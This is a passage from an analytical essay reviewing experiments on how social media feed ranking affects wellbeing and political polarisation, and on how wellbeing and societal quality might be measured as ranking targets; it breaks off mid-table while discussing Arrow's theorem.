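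The correlations that both sides rely on may be weaker evidence than either side admits. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental estimates in unpredictable directions. This is as much a problem for the pooled studies that find harm as for Ferguson's claim that the link is close to zero.

A small average effect can also hide a larger effect on a few people. The benefit of leaving Instagram seemed to be concentrated among women aged 18 to 24, although the team had not planned that comparison. On present evidence, large harm to the typical teenager looks unlikely, but serious harm to a vulnerable minority looks quite possible. None of these studies randomly assigned teenagers to differently ranked feeds, so they cannot separate the effect of engagement optimisation from the effects of lost sleep or comparison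 with friends.

### The holdouts that would settle it

In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users of its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a group held back from the change for six months. According to an internal document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, general wellbeing was the same in both groups. But both feeds relied heavily on predicted engagement, so the test could not show how removing it would affect wellbeing.

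A better test would give one random group the normal feed and another a feed ranked mainly by what people say they want, with the survey questions fixed in advance. It should last at least a year, because Facebook's users took up to two years to tire of the clickbait. At the end, everyone would try both feeds and choose which to keep, with neither set as the default.

If people with the second feed spent less time on it but returned as often, were more satisfied and chose to keep it, engagement would have been a poor guide to what they wanted. If they gradually stopped using it, felt no better and switched back, the companies would be largely right. A mixed result is likely, and researchers should break it down by age and by how much people used the platform before, since averages have already hidden a lot.

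The groups would have to be large because ranking changes usually shift broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. Researchers need about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, and about 39,000 for an effect of 0.02 SD. Few universities could run an experiment that large, but a large platform could do it easily.

Testing for a collective trap would require a different experiment, because a person who switches feeds alone is still under pressure to keep up with friends who use the old one. The platform would have to move whole universities or towns, chosen at random, to the new feed and compare them with people who switched alone. If only those who switched together were better off, competition between companies and individual settings would probably not produce that benefit, and the case for a common rule would be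 much stronger.

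## Does ranking change political attitudes?

If ranking changes users' politics, for example by making them despise their political opponents, it also affects people who never open the app, because users vote, hire and sit on juries. The public would then have a stronger claim to a say in the ranking objective than if the feed only wasted time, which mostly harms the user. Researchers have run several large experiments to find out whether ranking does change people's politics.

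Most studies of this question measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers ask people to rate each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own side 75 and the other side 35 has a gap of 40 degrees.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the 2020 American election, Meta agreed to run experiments on its platforms with outside academics led by Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker. Three of these experiments changed people's feeds from late September to late December.

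Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed. These users spent much less time on both platforms. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, they saw about half as much uncivil content on Facebook, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources there rose by more than two-thirds. After three months, they were not significantly less polarised than people with the ranked feed. They knew no more about the election and were no more or less likely to vote.

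Another experiment removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. According to Scimex, a science news service, this cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Participants knew less about the news as a result, but their polarisation did not change significantly.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the common worry that echo chambers polarise people. They recruited 23,377 Facebook users and gave a random group feeds that ranked posts lower if they came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Like-minded sources then supplied 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Most of the posts that replaced them came from politically neutral sources, not from opponents. None of eight measures of political attitudes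 changed detectably, including affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims.

Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more. That is good evidence that cutting back like-minded sources for a few months does not change attitudes much, but the experiment could have missed a smaller effect. In UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), Stroud and Tucker suggest that attitudes may have stayed the same because the experiments were too short, because people had already used the platforms for too long, or because people have many other sources of information.

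### Emergency changes during the experiments

Facebook changed its ranking while the experiments ran, making 63 temporary "break glass" changes around the election that were meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, 2024) pointed out that these changes altered the ordinary ranked feed, which was the comparison in Guess and colleagues' experiment. In separate data from Meta, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped with the experiment.

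The criticism bears most directly on Guess and colleagues' finding that untrustworthy sources had a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the newest-first feed. As a rough check, suppose the emergency measures had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment. Without them, its share would have been about 22% smaller than the newest-first feed's (0.591 ÷ 0.76 is about 0.78), which is roughly half the reported difference. The true correction could be larger or smaller, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the measures did not cover the whole experiment.

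The criticism of the polarisation result is more speculative. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of the measures, using a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. Facebook pushed down posts that its software judged likely to be hate speech or incitement, and posts containing keywords about voter fraud. The ranked feed was therefore probably calmer than usual, and an experiment comparing it with a newest-first feed could have missed harm that ranking does in normal times. But Facebook withdrew the keyword measure on 30 November and several others in early December, and the project's last survey ran from 9 to 23 December. Nobody has shown that the measures hid an effect on polarisation.

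Guess and colleagues stand by their results. The editors of *Science*, which published the study, added their own caution in a September 2024 editorial, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Critics also object to Meta's part in the research. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* criticizes academics for relying on the platforms' own classifiers, and Nyhan and colleagues did use Facebook's classifier to decide which sources were like-minded. However, Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence, but called the studies rigorous.

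### A week with fewer hostile posts

Experiments on real feeds are unusual because they generally need the platform's cooperation and rarely get it, as CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes. Researchers can avoid depending on the platform by changing the feed in the user's own browser. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did this on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. *Science* published the study under another title in 2025.

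The researchers used the scale of anti-democratic attitudes that Jia and colleagues had turned into instructions for a language model. They counted a political post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the scale's eight attitudes. About a tenth of what participants normally saw on X met that test. Participants used X as usual for three days, and then a browser extension reordered their feeds for seven days. Of the 1,256 participants, 727 took part in an experiment that pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and 529 took part in one that added more hostile posts, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group.

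| Experiment | Hostile posts seen | Warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −91% | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | +23% | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both intervals nearly reach zero, so either effect could be tiny or almost twice the estimate. The two experiments moved people in opposite directions, and short surveys inside the feed gave similar results (+3.24 and −2.56 degrees), which is reassuring. Most participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

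When people saw fewer hostile posts, they also felt less angry (by about 5 points on a 100-point scale) and less sad (by about 4) while scrolling. These differences had disappeared by the survey a day after the reordering stopped. The changes in warmth remained, but nobody knows how long they lasted after that.

The effect in the experiment is probably larger than an average user would experience in a week. The researchers accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political posts, and told them to use X every day during an election campaign. Someone who opens X twice a week for football sees far fewer hostile posts that a change in ranking could remove.

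Neither change significantly affected likes, reposts or time on X. Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts attracted more than other posts. A company might therefore be able to demote hostile posts without losing much engagement, but a study of 1,256 people is too small to rule out a loss of a few per cent.

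### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's existing ranking in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In 2023, users could choose between the ranked "For you" feed and a newest-first feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer.

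This design amounts to two experiments, because people had already been using one feed or the other. About half of the 1,206 people who started on the newest-first feed switched the algorithm on, and about half of the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed switched it off.

Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 19.6% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these opinions. Three times as many people took part in that half of the study, so a shortage of participants cannot explain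 the lack of change.

The researchers collected the posts that some participants would have seen in the ranked and newest-first feeds. The ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. Posts by political activists were 27% more common in it, and posts by news organisations were 58% less common. People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists. By the end of the study, their newest-first feeds therefore contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched it on.

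This helps to explain why switching off the ranked feed had no effect. If someone discovers an activist they like through the ranked feed, that activist will still appear in the newest-first feed, and the person has no particular reason to change their opinions back.

The explanation is plausible but not proven. Data on whom people followed cover only 556 of the 1,206 who began with the newest-first feed. People who had chosen that feed were also somewhat older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but these people may also differ in ways the survey did not measure, such as how much they want to control what they read. The shift in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

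Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation. The result also comes from one platform in one summer, when Elon Musk owned it, although Twitter had found a tilt to the right in its own comparison before he bought it. An algorithm that promoted activists on both sides might move opinions in a different direction, or in no overall direction.

### Five rankings for six months

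The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, led by Jonathan Stray, tested five alternatives to engagement ranking at once. Teams of researchers proposed algorithms, judges chose three, and the organisers added two of their own. A browser extension applied them to Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025 (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*). The sample was 9,386 American adults, including a control group of 2,729 who saw the platforms' ordinary ranking.

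The table gives each ranking's effect compared with the control group. Reported experience combines questions such as whether people had learned something useful or seen something "bad for the world". A dagger marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarisation (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
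| Move up posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| The same, and move down insults and outrage | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† |
| Replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of each party | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† |
| Replace political posts with ones both parties' supporters should value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† |
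| Add news from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† |

Together, the rankings reduced polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. The roughly 40-degree gap on the feeling thermometer narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The thermometer change is significant only at the looser 10% level, so the evidence comes mainly from the full index, which also measures how comfortable people are having friends in each party.

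Even the main result is not very firm. The researchers had named ten primary outcomes in advance, and an effect this close to the 5% threshold would not remain significant after a strict correction for ten tests. All five estimates point the same way, but they aren't independent, because every ranking was compared with the same control group. If that group had become slightly more polarised for some other reason, all five rankings would have looked successful. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues is better support because it came from different people and a different algorithm.

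People used the three platforms on their computers for only about eight and a half minutes a day, so changes that look small in minutes are larger as percentages. Time spent fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, but rose by about 11% on X. Total time fell by about 2%, which could be chance. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it does not know why X differed. Engagement ranking evidently did not maximize the time these users spent on X, which weakens the assumption that a healthier feed must cost a platform money.

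The worse experience people reported is a drawback, and it came mainly from the rankings that added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. Bad news is unpleasant, and both rankings showed people posts from accounts they had not chosen to follow. The ranking that moved down insults and outrage reduced polarisation by about as much without significantly worsening people's experience. On present evidence it looks like the best of the five, although the differences between them are too small to be sure.

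The ranking closest to bridging, which favours posts that both sides approve of, had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation. It also reduced time spent on X. This is disappointing for advocates of bridging but not decisive, because the team used a language model to predict what an average Republican and an average Democrat would value and had not systematically checked the predictions. Community Notes uses the judgements of real people instead. The bridging-like ranking also started in October, a month later than the first two.

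General trust in other people rose slightly. The experiment found no significant effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. Surprisingly, people who received extra news knew no more about it, though the test consisted of judging whether five headlines were true.

### How the results fit together

The null results of 2020 make a large effect unlikely, but they are statistically compatible with the small effects found later. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the gap between the parties had a standard deviation of 35 degrees. If Facebook users varied about as much in 2020, Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of about 4 degrees or more, nearly three times the 1.5 degrees that the later project found.

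The experiments also changed different parts of the feed. A newest-first feed contains less incivility but more posts from untrustworthy sources, and the effects of these two changes may cancel out. Reducing content from like-minded sources demotes their holiday photographs as well as their political posts, and politics made up only about 7% of a typical Facebook feed. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts most likely to cause hostility, on a platform where politics made up about a third of what their participants saw.

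Lasting follows may explain another part of the difference. The Meta experiments removed ranking for people who had used it for years. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who disclosed its internal documents, objected in 2023 that many users had already joined huge groups by the autumn of 2020, and that these groups would keep filling a newest-first feed (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Gauthier and colleagues' findings make that argument much stronger.

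But lasting follows cannot explain why, when Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on for people who had not been using it, those people's opinions changed but their affective polarisation didn't. Feelings about the two parties build up over a lifetime, whereas many people are still forming a view of a new war or a criminal case. A feed may therefore change what its users think about current events long before it changes whom they dislike. A feed designed to add or remove hostility directly could change both.

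Browser extensions leave most of people's scrolling unchanged because they work on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed the feed for a few minutes of each participant's day, and participants could still see the usual feed on their phones. A ranking that also covered phones might have a larger effect, but probably not in proportion to the extra time, since the first few hostile posts of the day may matter more than later ones.

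None of these experiments could measure what happens when everyone's feed changes. A participant with a calmer feed still has friends with ordinary feeds, who share what those feeds show them. Iyer mentions this as one possible reason for the null results of 2020, because people with a newest-first feed still saw posts that the algorithm had shown their friends. Politicians and journalists also had no reason to write differently for a few thousand volunteers. They might write differently if the whole platform changed, as European parties said they did after Facebook began rewarding comments and reshares in 2018.

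The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team expects these wider effects to make its rankings work better. That is reasonable for sharing, because less polarised people tend to share less polarising material. It is less certain for people who post for a living, since some would write more fairly but others would learn to imitate whatever the classifier scores as compassion or reasoning. The team had already dropped one classifier, meant to detect nuance, because it mostly rewarded long comments. If it had been used across a whole platform, thousands of people would have been looking for weaknesses like this.

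### Small effects on many people

A change of 0.027 SD is too small for anyone to notice in themselves, but it can matter across a whole population. Suppose a platform has 100 million adult users whose hostility towards the other party follows a bell curve, and the most hostile 5% would refuse to work beside one of its supporters. If everyone became 0.027 SD less hostile, that share would fall to about 4.73%, a drop of about 270,000 people.

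The example assumes that the most hostile people's attitudes change as much as everyone else's, and no experiment has shown that. Support for violence did not change, which is a reason to be careful. Political scientists also disagree about whether reducing affective polarisation makes people more committed to democracy. Warmer feelings between neighbours are worth having anyway, but they don't guarantee the larger benefits people often hope for.

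The five rankings worsened people's reported experience by 0.038 SD, slightly more than they reduced polarisation. If the reduction in polarisation matters because it affects millions of people, so does the worse experience, and somebody has to decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

Researchers often convert such effects into years. Affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so a fall of 1.5 degrees corresponds to two and a half years of increase. This conveys the size of the effect, but a new ranking does not undo whatever caused the increase, and its effect may fade once the old feed returns. Other interventions, such as a single conversation or a short video, lower polarisation by 5.4 degrees on average, but their effects wear off and somebody has to repeat them for each person, whereas a ranking can stay in place indefinitely.

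Gauthier and colleagues' results raise a different concern because participants' attitudes shifted towards one political side. If a million people switched from a newest-first feed to a ranked one and reacted like the participants, about 55,000 more of them would call the investigations into Trump unacceptable. The researchers did not measure votes and found no change in party loyalties, so their results are not evidence that X decides elections. But a company can produce a political tilt without intending to, and users have almost no way to detect it.

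Small average effects are therefore enough to justify public interest in what social media feeds reward, but not to show that ranking is the main cause of political division. They are a stronger reason to require companies to test for political effects than to ban engagement optimisation on the grounds that it has wrecked democracy.

### What a platform-wide trial would add

Only a platform can change the feed on every device for everyone in a place. An experiment that switched randomly chosen towns to the ranking would cover phones and what friends share with each other. It would also test for a collective trap and show whether local newspapers and candidates began to write differently. National politicians would be harder to study, since they write for the whole country and would hardly change their style for a few towns. To study their response, a platform might have to introduce the ranking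 in different countries at different times.

Such a trial would need a great many people, because neighbours resemble each other and each extra person in a town adds less information than a stranger would. Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people in each of 100 towns, half of them with the new ranking, and 1% of the variation in polarisation lies between towns. Then:

effective sample = 100,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.01) ≈ 9,100

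The trial would be as informative as one with about 9,100 unrelated people. With a simple comparison, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.06 SD, twice what the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found. Asking people the same questions beforehand would make the trial more sensitive. Even so, it would probably miss an effect that stayed at 0.03 SD, so it would mainly test whether changing everyone's feed produces the larger effects its supporters expect.

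A cheaper experiment could test whether a ranked feed has a lasting effect on the accounts people follow and the opinions they hold. A platform could randomly assign new users a ranked or newest-first feed, then move everyone to the same feed after six months. If the two groups still followed different accounts and held different opinions a year later, their first feed must have caused the difference, because it was assigned at random. Gauthier and colleagues could not run this test because their participants had been on X for some time and had already chosen a feed.

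Either trial would need a public record of every major change made to the ranking during the trial. Bagchi and colleagues note that researchers register their plans in advance but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms, so a company could improve its feed when it knows outsiders are studying it. With a public record, the company could still respond to an emergency, and researchers could account for the response.

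Testing a ranking on a whole town also raises ethical problems, because a platform cannot get consent from every resident and a trial near an election could favour one party. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content partly because increasing it seemed harder to justify, and Piccardi and colleagues added hostile posts only for volunteers, for a week. Holding a town trial well away from elections, and testing only rankings that researchers expect to reduce hostility, would lower the risk. But companies already change everyone's ranking without asking, and years after the 2020 election the public still does not know what most of Facebook's 63 emergency changes did.

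## Can wellbeing and the quality of a society be measured well enough to be targets?

A trial across whole towns could show that a new way of ranking feeds leaves people calmer, lonelier or better informed. Researchers need a view of what makes a life or a society go well before they can say whether the towns are better off. A company that wants to rank feeds on that basis also needs a measure that stays accurate when its engineers and millions of people who post are trying to raise the score.

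### Four accounts of a good life

Suppose a retired man spends his evenings on a feed of pleasant but false stories about miracle cures. He enjoys them, asks for more and never acts on them. Philosophers disagree about whether this feed is good for him, and a platform would measure different things depending on which theory of wellbeing it used.

Hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham think a life goes well when it contains much pleasure and little suffering. They would count the man's evenings as good and would have a platform ask people at random moments how they feel. In objecting to this view, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives anyone plugged into it whatever experiences they like. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to have friends, not just feel as if they do.

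Others think a life goes well when people get what they want. If behaviour reveals what people want, the man's viewing history is enough to tell whether he is getting it. A more demanding version of this view is based on what he would want if he knew the stories were false. This is close to the "long-term value" that Moehring and colleagues think feeds should be designed to provide. The economist Amartya Sen objects that people who have had little for a long time may learn to want little, so they can get what they want and still be badly off.

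Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, typically knowledge, friendship and achievement. They would want a platform to test what its users know and ask whether they see their friends. This theory explains what seems wrong with the man's evenings, but somebody has to write the list, and the man may fairly ask why it should apply to him.

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum look instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. In Sen's standard example, a fasting person and a starving person eat equally little, but only the one who is fasting could choose to eat. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including health, practical reason, ties to other people and play, while Sen would leave the list to public discussion. On this view it matters whether the man could easily find out that the cures are false,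 and leave the feed if he wished. Viewing data can't show that, because it doesn't record options that people have but don't use. A platform could instead ask a random sample of users to complete a task, such as stopping videos about dieting from appearing, and count how many succeed within five minutes.

The four accounts often agree. Severe depression is unpleasant, unwanted, bad for friendships and disabling, so a company doesn't have to choose between the accounts to know that its feed shouldn't cause it. They disagree in milder cases like the retired man's, which are probably much more common.

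### Asking people about their lives

The usual way to measure wellbeing is to ask people about it. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), guidance from an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, recommends one main question for official surveys: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Two more questions cover how worthwhile people find the things they do and how much pain they have had in the past week. Interviewers should ask all three early, because a question about health or money just before them can affect the answers.

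Life satisfaction is a considered judgement, so it fits the preference view better than the hedonist one. To measure feelings, the OECD recommends asking people how happy, worried, calm and sad they felt yesterday. Because any one person's day may have been unusual, it considers these questions unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people and would prefer at least 5,000. Many academic experiments are too small to meet that minimum, but a large platform could easily survey enough people.

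Connecting the answers to a feed is harder. Average life satisfaction in OECD countries was 7.3 in 2023, according to the OECD, and health, work and family affect it far more than any app is likely to. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, a ranking that improves life satisfaction by 0.05 standard deviations raises the average by 0.1 points. A large enough experiment can detect this, but nobody can work out which of the 300 videos a person watched last week contributed to it. A system that has to score each video therefore needs a proxy, such as whether the viewer thought the video was worth their time.

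*Position* (2026), a paper about chatbots, proposes that companies ask willing users how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation. It sensibly suggests using the answers only to evaluate the product at first, and training on them only after checking that the measure is valid. For larger studies, it recommends established questionnaires such as the PERMA Profiler. One of the Profiler's five parts is called engagement, which here means absorption in an activity rather than clicks or viewing time.

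### Dashboards and single scores

Governments have worked on broader measures for years. The OECD's wellbeing framework divides current wellbeing into 11 dimensions, including income, housing, health, safety, social connections and civic engagement. It adds four kinds of resources for the future, which it calls natural, human, social and economic capital. *How's Life? 2024* (2024) tracks these with more than 80 indicators and reports them side by side.

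Some of the indicators most relevant to social media rely on the oldest data. The OECD reports that people spend about six hours a week socialising, but this figure comes from time-use surveys that most countries last ran before 2018, and a few as long ago as 2006. It would therefore miss even a large drop in socialising caused by the spread of short-video feeds since then.

Bhutan calculates a single score. According to OPHI's *Gross National Happiness*, a guide from an Oxford research centre on poverty, the index gives equal weight to nine areas of life, from health and living standards to culture and use of time. These contain 33 indicators, and for each one a person either has enough or does not. Someone with enough in at least 66% of the weighted indicators counts as happy. The formula is:

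index = share who are happy + share not yet happy × their average sufficiency

In 2022 this came to 0.4808 + 0.5192 × 0.5789 = 0.781, up from 0.743 in 2010.

The cutoff would be a serious weakness if somebody optimised for the index. A person with enough in 65% of the indicators adds 0.65 to the total, and one at 66% adds 1. Lifting someone from 65% to 66% therefore raises the total by 0.35, while lifting a much worse-off person from 45% to 65% raises it by only 0.20. Bhutan does not seem to have exploited this, since the worst-off group shrank from 10.4% of the population to 6.4% between 2010 and 2022. But a recommender system trained to raise the index would favour people just below the cutoff, even if nobody intended it to.

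Bhutan's index is also closely tied to Bhutanese culture. The Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies' *GNH Indicators for GNH Index & GNH of Business Assessment* lists questions about prayer, meditation, karma and the importance of traditional etiquette. These are reasonable for a largely Buddhist country measuring itself, but a platform could hardly apply them to users in Brazil. The same document contains a version for companies, which covers pay, leave, emissions, customer satisfaction and the wearing of traditional dress. A social media company could do well on most of this regardless of how its feed affected people, because the assessment mainly concerns how a company treats its employees and the community around it.

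IEEE 7010, a standard that an international engineers' association published in 2020, applies directly to products. *IEEE 7010* (2020), an article introducing it, calls it one of the first international standards on the social and ethical implications of AI. According to IEEE (2020), the standard builds on existing wellbeing indices and consultation with the people affected, and its purposes include guiding product development and finding unintended users and effects. It is a recommended practice, so it is voluntary for companies, and it offers a way to assess a product rather than a formula for ranking posts.

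### From people to a society

People in a society can be contented even if its courts are corrupt, its scientists have stopped disagreeing with each other, or it is using up resources that future generations will need. Those who want feeds to serve civilisation as a whole therefore need measures besides surveys of individual happiness.

The most prominent recent attempt to measure wellbeing and the quality of a society is *Counting What Counts* (2026), written for the UN Secretary-General by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP. It proposes 31 indicators to use alongside gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of economic output. They include loneliness, the share of people who think most others can be trusted, and confidence in the civil service. The group accepts that adding up individual experiences cannot capture trust and cooperation between people, and that social cohesion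 involves more than loneliness.

Trust in government is an example of a measure that could work badly as a target. In 2023, 48% of people in OECD countries said they trusted their national government. A platform could probably raise that figure by ranking reports of corruption lower, and a government that had told it to raise trust would have little reason to object. A society needs people's trust in institutions to match how trustworthy those institutions are. Measuring that requires separate evidence of the institutions' honesty, because a survey of trust can't provide it.

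Measuring knowledge has a similar complication. The UN group counts children who reach a minimum level in reading and mathematics, but a society can know a great deal while each of its members knows little, provided they can tell whom to believe. A quiz on the week's headlines would not measure this, or the value of a few stubborn people pursuing an idea that everyone else thinks is wrong. A feed that made everybody equally well informed about the same things might leave fewer such people.

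These frameworks hardly measure creativity. Neither the UN's 31 indicators nor the OECD's 11 dimensions include it. Bhutan's index covers skill in 13 traditional crafts, such as weaving, blacksmithing and paper-making, but not newer creative skills such as making short films. To assess regard for future people, the frameworks measure what one generation leaves to the next, including soil, water, skills and institutions. That is arguably what matters in the end, but these measures reveal little about whether people care about future generations, and may take decades to change if people start to care.

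All these measures are updated too slowly to steer a feed. Data for several of the UN group's indicators arrive two to four years late, and Bhutan surveys its population every four or five years, while X has recently changed its ranking weights about once a month. Even with faster data, too many other things affect a country's wellbeing to isolate the effect of a feed. Finland ranked first and the United States 23rd in the 2026 World Happiness Report, according to the Nation Thailand's *Finland tops world happiness rankings again as Thailand slips to 52nd* (2026), although people in both countries use much the same apps. The report links heavy social media use to lower wellbeing among the young, but a national average cannot show which platform is responsible, let alone which ranking weight.

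Researchers can get closer to measuring the quality of a society by measuring narrower outcomes in randomly chosen towns, such as whether residents can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, whether they join local groups, and whether they would pay now to prevent harm in fifty years. These measures are still proxies, and their connection to a flourishing civilisation is largely a matter of judgement.

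### When researchers hid toxic posts

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how hiding toxic content affects users. The researchers recruited Americans who used Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers and installed a browser extension. Software estimated what share of human raters would call each post or comment toxic, which roughly means rude enough to drive someone out of a discussion. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid everything with an estimated share above a third. One control group saw everything, and for another the extension hid a similar share of posts at random.

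The researchers ran the experiment during the 2024 presidential campaign and again in the summer of 2025. The main analysis included 664 people who answered standard screening questionnaires for anxiety and depression at the start and six weeks later.

The filter cut toxic material from 7.75% of what people saw to 0.05%, but their symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse by 0.15 SD (95% confidence interval roughly 0.05 to 0.25). That is 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1 point on a 27-point depression scale. At the start, 31% of participants had at least moderate symptoms on one of the questionnaires, and the filter raised this share by about 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts had no such effect, so gaps in the feed do not explain the result.

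Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think that toxic posts also provide company. People with the filter, which hid toxic posts, became lonelier by 0.34 SD. The effect was larger for those who saw more posts from ordinary people in their own circles and fewer from pages and public figures, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organised by topic. Much of the hidden political material came from the user's own side. On Facebook, 48% of toxic political posts aligned with the user's party and 11% with the other party. Hiding such posts may make the feed feel empty to someone whose friends are all angry about an election.

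The explanation is less well supported than the main result. Only the second round of the study measured loneliness both before and after, so the 0.34 comes from about 170 people. Adding later answers from the first round lowers it to 0.21. People also reported loneliness and symptoms in the same survey, so low mood may have made them feel lonely rather than the reverse.

Even the main result needs replicating. Fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled were included in the analysis, although dropping out was unrelated to having the filter. The harm was more than twice as large as the benefit of leaving Facebook for six weeks in the 2020 deactivation experiment, which is surprising for a change that affected one item in 13. Fairly small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it. The much larger Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no significant change in wellbeing, although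 one of its rankings moved insults down the feed. On the other hand, people who scrolled far enough could still see those insults, and the worsening in the filter study was still about 0.13 SD at twelve weeks.

The study also covered only readers on desktop computers, and only over a period of weeks. It did not measure the effect on people the posts attacked, or any violence such posts encourage. The researchers therefore do not want platforms to stop moderating. They suggest warning labels that let users decide whether to look, and less strict moderation of posts from friends than of posts from public figures.

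If a platform had measured the health of its feed by the share of toxic posts, it would have recorded a fall of more than 99%, and only a separate survey could have revealed that users felt worse. Even if the result is entirely correct, somebody still has to weigh a modest harm to readers against protection for the people under attack.

### How the weights decide the winner

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on that weighing. A platform has tested two rankings. Ranking A improves social cohesion by 0.10 SD but worsens mental health by 0.05 SD. Ranking B leaves cohesion unchanged and improves mental health by 0.02 SD.

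| | Equal weights | Triple weight on mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05 |
| Ranking B | 0 + 0.02 = 0.02 | 0 + 0.06 = 0.06 |
| Winner | A | B |

The order reverses once mental health counts for more than about 1.4 times as much as cohesion (0.10 ÷ 0.07). No experiment can determine whether mental health should count for that much more. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they treat one standard deviation of cohesion as worth the same as one of mental health, and the size of a standard deviation depends on how much people differ on that measure.

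The averages also don't show how the harm is distributed. A fall of 0.05 SD could mean that everyone feels very slightly worse, or that a tenth of users get worse by 0.5 SD and the rest don't change. Many people would accept the first for the sake of cohesion and refuse the second, but both produce the same score. Even if everyone agreed on equal weights, a test with 5,000 people per ranking couldn't make the platform confident that A was ahead, because A's lead of 0.03 would be only about one standard error (assuming that the two measures vary independently).

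The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP reviewed several ways to set weights. Statistical methods can derive them from patterns in the data, but this hides the value judgements instead of removing them. Equal weights are easy to explain but essentially arbitrary. Experts or the public can choose weights by deliberating, but the result depends on how organisers frame the question and who takes part. Researchers can infer weights from what people say they would trade, or from how strongly each part of life predicts their overall satisfaction. The group favoured having a few headline numbers in principle, but its members could not agree on one. According to the United Nations (2026), governments have since split in the same way, with some wanting no headline number, some a few and some a single index.

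Could a platform avoid weights by using only the order in which each measure places the rankings? The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this cannot work in general. Add a ranking C and a measure of public knowledge to the example, and suppose the measures give these orders:

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | A | B | C |
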